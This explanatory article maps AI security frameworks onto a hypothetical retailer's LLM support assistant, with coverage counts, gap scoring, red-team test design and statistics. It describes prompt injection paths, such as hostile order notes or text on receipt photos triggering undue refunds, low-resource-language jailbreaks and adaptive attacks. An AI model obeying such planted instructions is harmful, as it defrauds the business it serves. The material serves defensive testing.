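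OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* 2.0.0, an earlier version from spring 2026, included 41 vulnerabilities from three lists, according to its documentation. Each mapping file covers one list and one framework, and a reader can look up which of the framework's controls address a given vulnerability. The retailer would probably start with the file for FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, because it refers to the control families of SP 800-53.

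The project also offers a web application, advertised as giving a coverage score in 60 seconds. The user selects the frameworks the organisation implements, and the application shows the gaps. The score measures how well those frameworks match the vulnerabilities, on the assumption that the organisation has applied them everywhere. A retailer that follows a framework in its web shop but not in its assistant would get the same score as one that follows it in both. Users can upload results from testing tools to validate the score, which should help if the tools attacked the retailer's own assistant and not just the underlying model.

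Versions need checking as well. The spring documentation used the 2025 codes for the LLM list and version 4.0.3 of OWASP's verification standard, which has since reached 5.0.0.

### NIST's overlays

NIST's overlay project starts from its control catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST describes the planned overlays as a voluntary starting point to use alongside an organisation's existing controls.

NIST (2026) outlined the method in January in an annotated outline for its overlay on predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. NIST first maps the attacks in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls. It then identifies the controls it assumes an organisation already has, namely those in the moderate baseline, a preselected set for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case.

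The entry for least privilege (AC-6) is an example of tailoring. It records that the control is in the moderate baseline and applies throughout the system's life, and it lists the attacks the control addresses. The added guidance extends the control to non-human identities such as AI agents and suggests giving each service its own account, with access only to specific data. The retailer would therefore give the assistant a separate account in the order system, with only the rights its job requires.

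The outline works through eleven controls in this way, five of which are in the moderate baseline. NIST left the requirement text of all eleven unchanged and added guidance on how each applies to AI, so it found the existing requirements usable, at least for these examples. For vulnerability scanning, it also suggested when to scan, including after significant changes to the model.

In its overlay, NIST assumes that an organisation has a working security programme and has implemented the whole moderate baseline. A private retailer may never have done so. If it reads the overlay as a complete list of what it lacks, it will miss any gaps in the baseline itself. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption and intends to revisit it.

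One of the examples would also mislead a team that copied it to an LLM application. The outline recommends detecting unauthorised commands by checking input for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may be reasonable for a system that predicts machine failures from sensor data, but for a chat assistant it invites the comparison with SQL injection that David C called dangerous, because a hostile instruction need not contain anything that looks like a command.

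The overlay the retailer needs doesn't exist yet. NIST plans five volumes, one each on the method, predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. It originally aimed to publish a first draft early in US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target for the first two volumes to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026, and planned final versions of all five for 2027.

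In May 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* listed only the taxonomy of attacks among the project's publications. On 20 October, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, replacing "Securing AI Systems" with "Super Intelligence Systems". In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still announced no draft overlay, and its newest overlay text was the January outline, so the schedule appears to have slipped.

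A finished overlay will also need stable names for attacks. NIST reports that participants at the January workshop where it presented the outline called for a consistent AI taxonomy. The outline cites attack codes from the 2025 edition, so those references will need checking once that edition's successor, now in draft, is final.

### MITRE's SAFE-AI

*SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), provides a more complete mapping to SP 800-53. It takes threats based on ATLAS and divides an AI system into four elements: the environment it runs in, the software platform, the model and the data. For each threat, it lists the relevant SP 800-53 controls under each element and describes the residual risk that remains after the controls are in place. Neither the OWASP appendix nor the NIST outline has a comparable column.

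For indirect prompt injection, the table lists six controls, all under the platform:

- least privilege (AC-6);
- review of audit records (AU-6);
- access restrictions for change (CM-5);
- malicious code protection (SI-3);
- system monitoring (SI-4);
- input validation (SI-10).

The retailer could put one of its twelve controls beside every entry. Order-API authorisation limits what the assistant can reach, code review restricts changes, and the web application firewall scans for malicious input. Central logging supports monitoring and audit review, and schema validation checks input. Even with all six rows filled, a note could still trigger an undue refund. According to the entry on residual risk, injected text can come from any uncontrolled source, so "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be".

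The row on excessive agency is more helpful for this path. In it, Kressel and colleagues recommend limiting the functions, permissions and autonomy of the assistant's tools, requiring human approval for its actions, and implementing authorisation in downstream systems. The order API is one such system, and the retailer has no rule there about refund amounts. A team that searched only under "prompt injection" would miss this advice.

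SAFE-AI also lists 100 SP 800-53 controls that AI may affect. According to its baseline column, 78 are in the moderate baseline, 7 are only in the high baseline and 15 are in none. An organisation with the moderate baseline would therefore nominally have more than three-quarters of the listed controls before looking at its AI system. Penetration testing is one of the seven controls only in the high baseline, so that organisation might have little evidence that its controls work.

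Kressel and colleagues provide interview questions with model answers to help assessors gather evidence. For the question of what input validation the platform has to prevent indirect prompt injection, the model answer is a sentence with a blank for the name of the checks. A system owner can fill in the blank truthfully without knowing whether the checks stop any attacks, so an assessor should also ask for test results.

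The framework dates from April 2025 and covers AI in general, but some rows show a narrower origin. One discusses Google's DocumentAI, and another mentions a gatekeeper at the IRS, the US tax authority. A retailer can use the table to find candidate controls, but the listed threats may fit document processing at a tax office better than a shop's chatbot.

### Four counts of the retailer's coverage

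The retailer's team first fills in a table with one row per OWASP category and lists at least one control in every row. It then counts the 24 paths in three stricter ways. A path has a control *somewhere* if the retailer operates a relevant control anywhere, even if the path bypasses it. It has a control *on the path* if an attack along the path has to pass that control. It has a *tested* control if someone has attacked the application along that path and recorded that the control limited the harm.

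| Category | Control in the category table | Paths | Somewhere | On the path | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Web application firewall | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Order-API authorisation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | Order-API authorisation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Supply Chain | Dependency scanning | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Single sign-on | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
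| Unbounded Consumption | Request-count limit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation | Central logging | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Secrets vault | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Single sign-on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Improper Output Handling | Template encoding | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **15** | **9** | **5** |

The same application's coverage is 100 per cent when counted by category, 62.5 per cent by controls that exist somewhere, 37.5 per cent by controls on the path and about 21 per cent by tested controls. All four figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and only the last two concern protection of the assistant.

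Single sign-on counts as a control for vector weaknesses because it can distinguish staff from customers, but it doesn't protect the retailer's articles for staff. These are in the same search index as the public help articles, and the search that fills the context ignores who is asking, so a customer's question can bring up a staff article. Prompt injection has a tick because of the firewall, but the firewall doesn't recognise hostile instructions in ordinary language. Order-API authorisation is the control that helps on two of the four paths, and it helps only partly.

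The percentages depend on how the team divided the paths. If it split one well-tested path into three, the tested share would rise from 5 of 24 to 7 of 26, or from 21 to 27 per cent, with no change in security. The retailer can use the percentages to track its own progress, provided the list of paths stays the same or the team recalculates the old figure, but they are a poor basis for comparing two companies. They also give every path equal weight, although an undue refund matters far more than a harmless leak.

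### Ranking the gaps

For the ranking, the team scores each path on three scales. Impact runs from 1, a nuisance, to 5, a loss that threatens the business. Exposure measures how easily someone can reach the start of the path. It is 5 if anyone with a free account can do so, 4 if the person must place an order, and 1 if the attacker must already have broken into another system. Coverage estimates the share of the harm that controls on the path stop, to the nearest quarter. The team caps it at 0.5 until somebody has tested the controls. The priority of a gap is then:

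**priority = impact × exposure × (1 − coverage)**

| Attack path | Impact | Exposure | Coverage | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order note triggers an undue refund | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 12 |
| An answer reveals a help article meant for staff | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| A tampered help article sends customers to a false payment page | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| The system prompt leaks but holds no secret | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
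| A customer reads a stranger's order through the chat | 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 5 |

The refund path scores 4 × 4 × 0.75 = 12. Its coverage of 0.25 reflects order-API authorisation, which protects other customers' orders but leaves the attacker's own unprotected. The leaked prompt scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. No control prevents the leak, and anyone with an account can attempt it, but it does little damage. A team that ranked by missing controls alone would put the leak first.

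One weakness of the multiplication is that impact and exposure are ordinal scores, which rank levels without measuring the distance between them. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Labels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would preserve the order of the five impact levels equally well. With those labels, the tampered article would score 8 × 2 × 1 = 16 and overtake the staff article, which would stay at 2 × 5 × 1 = 10, even though nothing about the application had changed.

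If one path scores at least as high as another on impact, exposure and missing coverage, it will never fall below it, however the team spaces the scales. The leaked prompt can't overtake the staff article, for example. The refund path isn't guaranteed to stay above the leaked prompt, because its exposure is lower and its coverage is higher. It still leads by 24 to 5 on the doubled impact scale, but the team should defend that ranking by explaining the harm, not by citing the scores.

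Small disagreements between reviewers can affect the ranking as much as spacing does. If one reviewer gives the refund path an impact of 3 and the leaked prompt an impact of 2, the scores become 9 and 10, and the order reverses. The team can check for this by moving each score one step up and down and noting which paths change places. If two paths swap easily, putting them in the same priority band is more honest than ranking one above the other.

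Paths with equal scores can carry very different risks. The last two rows of the table both score 5, but one describes a harmless leak that nothing prevents and the other a serious breach that only a single control limits. If the order API's check fails after a software update, that path jumps from 5 to 20, while the leaked prompt remains at 5. A coverage of 1 would be even more misleading, because it reduces the priority to zero whatever the impact. The retailer therefore keeps a separate list of every path with an impact of 4 or more and reviews those paths regardless of score. If it has records of losses and of how often attacks occur, it can replace the ordinal scores with estimates in pounds per year, because loss and frequency figures can be meaningfully multiplied.

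The formula also treats each path separately, although one fix can improve several. Five of the retailer's 24 paths end in the refund tool, including the order note, an instruction typed into the chat and an accidental misreading of the refund rules. A check in the order API that holds refunds above £100 for a person's approval would limit the loss on all five. It would work even when the model has been deceived, which fits Steve Wilson's advice in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled".

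On the order-note path, the new check might raise coverage from 0.25 to 0.5, the maximum for an untested control, and lower the priority from 12 to 8. Refunds below £100 would still go through, so an attacker could request £99 several times. The team should record the remaining risk for whoever has to accept it.

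## Testing whether a mapped control works

The retailer's scoring rule caps an untested control's coverage at 0.5. A few well-chosen tests may be enough for ordinary code, but an LLM can respond differently to the same text, so one failed attack is weak evidence that the control works.

### Three grades of evidence

The retailer's map already distinguishes controls that are only deployed on an attack path from those that someone has also tested there. Its weakest grade is for controls that are only documented, meaning a policy, design or contract requires them.

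The retailer's £100 rule is documented but not yet deployed, because it exists only in the system prompt. Once developers add the check to the order API, a configuration record and the log of a trial refund will show that it is deployed. The rule will count as tested only after someone has tried to get a refund over £100 past it and kept the results.

A deployed control can still fail. *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), an article by Kroll, a consultancy that sells security tests, describes an online pharmacy's chatbot with a content filter in front of the model. Kroll's testers got past the filter and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs. SecurityBrief UK reports that 86 per cent of organisations in a survey deploy tools from outside vendors without proof of security testing.

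A test that the control fails is also good evidence, but it should lower the coverage score. The team needs to keep the raw logs whether the control passes or fails. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses counts rebuilt from printed percentages because the sample log was not kept, so nobody can recalculate its error margins from the original data.

### From a risk category to a test

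A risk category is too broad to test, but an attack path is specific enough. The retailer's team turns its order-note path into this test:

| Part of the test | Order-note path |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get a refund on a £60 order that arrived intact |
| Entry point | The delivery notes that a customer types at checkout |
| Conditions | The live model version, system prompt and settings, with all existing controls switched on |
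| Success criterion | The order API's log shows a refund on the test order |
| Number of attempts | 300 differently worded notes, each on a new order |
| What counts as fixed | No refund in 300 new attempts, while the assistant still refunds at least 95 of 100 genuine complaints |

The team chooses the thresholds and should set them before the test. Otherwise, it will be tempted to call any result a pass.

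*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses similar scenarios, in which an agent receives a legitimate task and reads data containing an attack while working on it. To make results comparable, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) keeps the task, the source, the harmful outcome and the position of the planted text fixed, and varies only the text itself. It records whether the attack succeeded and, separately, whether the agent completed the user's task. The retailer needs both results, because an assistant that refused every refund would resist the attack but fail legitimate refund requests.

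A test through the wrong entry point can miss a flaw. One of Kroll's retail clients had an application that read photographs of receipts and issued refunds automatically. The testers placed text over a photograph, and the application approved a refund that should have gone to manual review. Typing hostile messages into a chat window would not have tested the image input.

Test conditions can change the result severalfold. VentureBeat reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them.

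The criterion for success can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that try to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. One attack translated the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. It succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when the researchers counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7 per cent of the time when another model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. When the researchers read the 50 selected replies from one of the models, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

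Partial success needs a definition as well. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) scored the same 14,560 agent runs with two methods. The rates of full success were close, at 5.6 and 5.3 per cent, but the rates of partial compliance were 2.0 and 7.3 per cent. In the retailer's case, the assistant might follow an attacker's instruction to request an undue refund, and the order API might reject the request. The team should count such cases separately, because the model obeyed the attacker even though the harm didn't occur.

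A judge that makes mistakes distorts low success rates most. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula:

**measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts as successes × (1 − true rate))**

Suppose the true success rate is 1 per cent, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of real successes but counts 2 per cent of failures as successes. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or about 2.9 per cent, nearly three times the true rate. Reading the refund log avoids most of this error, because the log shows whether the order API issued a refund.

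The assistant would grant some undue refunds even without an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, corrects for this by running the same model on harmless documents and subtracting that baseline. If the assistant refunds 5 per cent of intact orders with a hostile note and 2 per cent without one, the note accounts for three percentage points. The other two are a misinformation problem, which the retailer also has to fix.

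The planned check on refunds above £100 needs a different test. Testers can skip the model and send refund calls for £100, £100.01 and £150 straight to the order API, as if an attacker had already taken control of the assistant. The check is ordinary code that returns the same result for the same input, so a few of these calls reveal more than hundreds of chats. Testers should also try the known loophole of making several £99 refunds on one order.

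### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. The figure is ambiguous unless the tester states how many attempts were made at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The first had 392 attempts at each goal and the second had one, so the scores could not show which method was better.

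If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

An attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 98 per cent chance in 392. A control that fails 20 per cent of the time would still pass a single test four times out of five.

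Nguyen and colleagues observed this with Llama 2, a small model from 2023. They sent it 50 harmful requests in plain wording, 100 times each. For half of the requests, their stricter judge counted at least one reply as harmful, although some of the 100 replies were incoherent or off the subject. A tester who asked once and saw a refusal could easily have recorded a pass.

The same formula shows which success rates a tester can rule out after a run of failed attacks. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. By convention, a tester rules out a rate at 95 per cent confidence if the chance of seeing no successes at that rate is less than 5 per cent. Three hundred failures therefore rule out rates above about 1 per cent, but not lower ones. For at least a few dozen attempts, the limit is approximately 3 divided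 by the number of attempts.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*DefenseComposer* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula, which gives a limit of 8.8 per cent for 40 runs. The row for 129 corresponds to a real test in which Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios.

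The retailer's control could pass all 300 attempts in the test and still have a true failure rate near 1 per cent. At that rate, a fraudster who placed 100 orders with hostile notes would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one undue refund. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, the failure rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent, and showing that would take around 3,000 attempts without a failure. Limiting the loss through the order API may take the team less work than proving that the model rarely errs.

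### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect the next. Neither is quite true in practice. Suppose an attack always succeeds in half of a test's scenarios and never succeeds in the other half. The average success rate is then 50 per cent whether the attacker makes one attempt or a thousand.

Real results lie between this extreme and the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the success rate in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm, was 4.7 per cent at one attempt, 33.6 per cent at ten and 63 per cent at 100. The formula, applied to the first figure, predicts 38 per cent at ten attempts and 99 per cent at 100. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some attacks or scenarios were far harder than others. CAISI saw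 a similar pattern when it raised the number of attempts on five tasks from one to 25. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, while the formula predicts nearly 100.

Repeating the same text also makes attempts less independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* estimates, from tests on a very small model, that at least one of ten varied attempts would succeed 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for ten copies of one prompt.

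Dependence between runs also weakens a result with no successful attacks. If the retailer sent ten notes 30 times each and all 300 attacks failed, the test would still cover only ten wordings. If each wording always gave the same result, the 300 runs would amount to ten trials, and an attack success rate of up to 26 per cent would still be possible. The test plan therefore uses 300 different notes.

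Averaging success rates across different attack goals can also mislead. The five tasks in CAISI's test ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A low success rate for the ransom task may matter more than a high one for the harmless email, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. The retailer should likewise separate the success rate for obtaining undue refunds from the rate for leaking prompts.

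### Detectors and false alarms

Some controls flag suspicious text so that the application can block it or pass it to a person. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal requests, and one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million requests, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 normal requests, which is about 105 false alarms for every attack caught.

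On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and normal requests, 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. A supplier can quote that figure truthfully, but the retailer's staff would soon stop reading the alerts. To produce only one false alarm per attack caught, the detector would have to flag fewer than one normal request in 10,000.

Test sets that contain only attacks cannot reveal this problem. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) gave ten models 100 hostile prompts, ten for each OWASP category, and asked whether each prompt was safe. The best model detected 76 per cent of them, but a program that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. With only ten prompts per category, a single answer changes a category's score by ten percentage points. The main limitation is that the benchmark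 tests only whether a model recognises attacks, so a retailer cannot learn from it whether an attack would make its own refund tool pay out.

*Confidently Wrong* counts an attack as successful only if the detector misses the text and a live model then follows the instructions in it. For the retailer, the relevant number is the share of attacks that get past the detector, mislead the model and produce a refund.

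### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a saved collection of attacks that a team runs in the same form each time. It takes little effort to run and shows whether a change has made the application worse. But it contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, while a real attacker reads the assistant's answer and tries something else.

Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted older ones well. On tasks not used to develop the attacks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. That model dates from 2024, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in recent Claude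 models. They withstood almost all attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds.

People are also good at adapting their attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was successfully attacked at least once. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a customer of the retailer could not.

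The retailer needs both kinds of test. A fixed set of attacks can run automatically, but its attacks should concern orders and refunds. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that prompts from outside an application's field can give a misleading score. For the paths with the highest impact, the team also gives a skilled tester a few days to invent new attacks, and adds those that work to the fixed set. The 3-divided-by-*n* limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, not to new kinds that a tester might invent.

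### What penetration testers report

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, publishes the most detailed recent figures on LLM applications. They come from its customers' tests.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of LLM findings that were serious (high risk or above) | 32% | 32% |
| Share of serious LLM findings that customers fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Time to fix them, where customers did | 19 days | 36 days |
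| Penetration tests of all kinds in the dataset | over 16,000 | over 16,500 |

The 2025 figures come from Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) and Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026). In the 2026 data, only 12 per cent of findings across all types of test were high risk. Customers fixed 77 per cent of serious findings in APIs, about twice the share they fixed in LLM applications.

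The 32 per cent is a share of findings, so it does not show how many LLM applications have a serious flaw. It would also rise if testers reported fewer minor flaws. Cobalt takes the unchanged figure as proof that the problem is more than a first-year effect. But the second figure only weakly confirms the first, because the 2026 data cover five years and so overlap with the data behind the 2025 report.

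The LLM sample may also be small. The 2025 report doesn't give its size, but it lists the seven most common kinds of finding in 2024, from SQL injection at 19.4 per cent to overreliance on the model at 2.4 per cent. The smallest total that produces all seven percentages is 165 findings, though much larger totals would also fit. Prompt injection's share of findings rose from 11.5 per cent in that list to 37.6 per cent in the 2026 data. The rise could reflect real growth, a different mix of customers, or testers looking harder for prompt injection.

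In both years, customers left most serious LLM findings open. In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes this largely to flaws inside the models, which customers often cannot repair. That is plausible, but customers can often limit the damage elsewhere, as the retailer plans to do in its order API. Cobalt also regards the longer repair time as progress, arguing that teams have moved on to harder problems. The comparison of repair times is unreliable, since the 2025 report calls the 19 days a mean and the 2026 article calls both figures medians.

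Cobalt benefits from alarming results, and its 2025 report ends with an offer of its services. The report also states that 78 per cent of security teams had seen automated scanners alone miss critical flaws, a finding that suits a company that employs human testers. The Cyentia Institute analysed the 2026 data independently, but the data still came from organisations that had chosen to become Cobalt customers. The retailer can use the figures as a reason to test its assistant and track the repairs, but they are too uncertain to serve as a benchmark for its own results.

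### When to test again

A test result applies only to the configuration that was tested. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system prompt and sampling settings as part of the system they measure, so changing either creates a different system. On the retailer's map, a control that passed its test goes back from "tested" to "deployed" on every path a change affects. Four kinds of change should trigger a retest.

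**A new model version.** A more capable model isn't always safer. In the competition with 13 models, CAISI found no uniform link between capability and the number of successful attacks. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the retailer should request a fixed version or, if it can't get one, repeat the tests on a schedule.

**A new tool** adds a sink, and a model that is safe in one setting may be easy to attack in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Without safeguards, when the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded on 17.8 per cent of single attempts and at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent of cases. If the retailer lets its assistant change delivery addresses, the refund tests will not show whether an attacker can use that tool to steal parcels.

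If the assistant starts reading product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text into its context. The team has to add the new paths to the map before it can test them.

A support manager may reword the refund rules in the prompt several times a month, but the retailer's penetration test is yearly. The fixed set should therefore run before each edit goes live, as automated tests do for a code change. An edit that changes what the assistant may do, such as a higher refund limit, needs the full 300 attempts and a new review by a skilled tester.

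## What ordinary application security already covers, and where it needs adjusting

Testing every attack path takes time, so a team will want to know how much of the risk its existing security programme already handles. OWASP's *General controls*, part of its AI Exchange guide, optimistically advises organisations to extend their secure development practices to AI rather than create a separate framework. NIST's overlays also assume that a working programme exists. Such advice makes most sense if the flaws in LLM software are mostly familiar ones, which can be checked against public records of those flaws.

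### The flaws in 295 security advisories

The best evidence comes from GitHub's security advisories, public notices of flaws in open-source packages. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "embeddings", and found 295 that matched.

A keyword can match by accident, so the researchers read the documentation of all 133 affected packages. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, exist mainly to run or coordinate LLMs. Another 16, with 34 advisories, often support LLM applications but also work without them. The researchers excluded the other 33, which had little to do with LLMs, and drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260 advisories. Two researchers independently assigned each sampled advisory to one or more categories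 of the 2025 OWASP list. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for chance) of 0.76.

The sample contained 55 weakness types from MITRE's CWE catalogue, and the researchers found none specific to LLMs. Supply chain was the largest OWASP category, with 44 advisories. The most common pairing of category and weakness was supply chain with operating-system command injection, in which a program passes hostile input to the operating system as part of a command. This pairing appeared nine times, followed by excessive agency with command injection, which appeared eight times.

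GitHub's advisories are good evidence that code review, scanning and patching remain useful, since these controls exist to deal with the kinds of flaws the advisories report. They are weaker evidence of where the risk lies. They cover packages that other developers install, so a large supply chain category is to be expected. Maintainers also choose the weakness codes, and can file a flaw involving hostile input in prompts as ordinary command injection even though CWE has a specific entry for it, CWE-1427.

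No advisory in the sample concerned system prompt leakage or misinformation. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since if seven or more of the 260 advisories had concerned misinformation, a random sample of 100 would have missed them all less than 5 per cent of the time. The more likely reason is that an advisory needs an affected package and a range of versions, and a support assistant that invents a returns policy has neither. Misinformation ranked near the top in OWASP's own incident data, which included a database of AI harms.

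The sample may also help explain why prompt injection ranked so low in that incident data. Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in 18 advisories, at least 13 of which also involved improper output handling or excessive agency. A classifier that gave each incident only one category could therefore have put most such cases in another category.

### Flaws that need the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components that a bug bounty platform for AI software lists as targets. Five researchers reviewed how each attack works and found that only 41 vulnerabilities, or 1.4 per cent, depended on an action by an LLM, such as writing a database query or choosing a tool. The true share in LLM applications is probably higher, because the platform covers machine learning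 in general and the researchers did not count unclear cases.

These 41 flaws were unusually serious, with slightly more than half rated "critical", the highest severity. They were also harder to repair. When Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of an AI repair agent and a model, the average success rate was 10.8 per cent lower than for other flaws. Many of the failed patches either stopped the attack but broke the feature, or kept the feature but left the attack possible. Existing controls therefore cover nearly all flaws by number, but a team that sets its priorities by number will leave some of the most serious ones until last.

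For each OWASP category of LLM risk, Singh and colleagues looked for a web weakness with a similar entry point, way of processing input, broken security boundary and result. They found CWE counterparts for nine of the ten categories. Misinformation has none because it exploits people's trust rather than a coding fault.

The conventional weaknesses that Singh and colleagues match to LLM risks often differ from those that Shifat and colleagues found in advisories. Singh and colleagues match excessive agency with missing authorisation and missing authentication, while Shifat and colleagues mostly found it alongside command injection. Both can be right, because the first mapping is based on the principle that failed and the second on the code that needed repair. A team that configured its code scanner from only one of these mappings would miss flaws that appear in the other.

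The table lists the seven OWASP categories for which an existing control is at least a starting point. The second column shows how many of the 100 sampled advisories fall into each category, and some fall into several.

| Category | Advisories | Carries over | Must change | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 20 | Least privilege | Separate limits for the assistant, the user and each call | Proof that a permitted call is what the user wanted |
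| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Request limits | Limits on tokens, steps and cost | A reliable cost forecast before a request runs |
| Supply chain | 44 | Dependency scanning | An inventory that includes models, data and agent skills | A test that rules out hidden behaviour in a model |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Change control | Approval of edits to text the model retrieves | Reliable detection of false text that looks genuine |
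| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | Access control | A permission check at retrieval | A way to stop stolen vectors from revealing text |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | Access control and data minimisation | Limits on what enters the context | Access checks on what a model has memorised |
| Misinformation | 0 | Functional testing | Business rules enforced in code | A security control for wrong answers in free text |

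### Least privilege for which identity?

Least privilege is easy to apply when one person or program makes a request. When a customer asks the retailer's assistant for a refund, the request involves the customer, the assistant and the code that runs the assistant, so the team has to decide whose permissions should govern the refund.

A wrong choice of account can go unnoticed because every sign-in succeeds. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a tool that should read only the current user's documents but connects through an account with access to everyone's. It also describes a tool that only needs to read a database but uses an account that can change and delete records.

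AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, separates three identities and sets different limits on each. Applied to the retailer, they would work like this:

- The **service identity** belongs to the assistant as a program. It may read orders and request refunds, but it may not change prices or delete records, whoever is chatting.
- The **transaction identity** exists for a single call. It may refund one named order, up to the amount the customer paid, and it expires after five minutes.
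- The **user identity** is the signed-in customer. The order API uses it to check who owns the order.

A call should succeed only if the user, service and transaction identities all permit it. Without the user identity, the assistant could reach every customer's orders. Without limits on the service identity, the assistant could do anything the customer can do, such as change the account's password. Without the transaction identity, someone who stole the assistant's credentials during one chat could use them later on the customer's other orders.

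The retailer currently checks only the user identity, which cannot stop a refund that is not owed when the attacker is the authorised user. In that case, the limit has to come from the service or transaction identity.

Some agents run without a user. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a person from those that a schedule, an alarm or another agent starts. Suppose the retailer later runs its assistant every night to refund parcels that couriers report as lost. No customer is signed in, so the ownership check has no customer to verify. If a developer makes the job work by exempting it from the check, the retailer's best-tested control no longer applies to those refunds.

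Existing roles can also be too broad. If the retailer gives the assistant the role that support staff already have, the assistant may also be able to issue vouchers and merge accounts. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends building roles around small tasks instead of teams, separating reading from writing, and requiring additional approval for high-impact actions. The retailer could use one role for looking up orders and another for requesting refunds.

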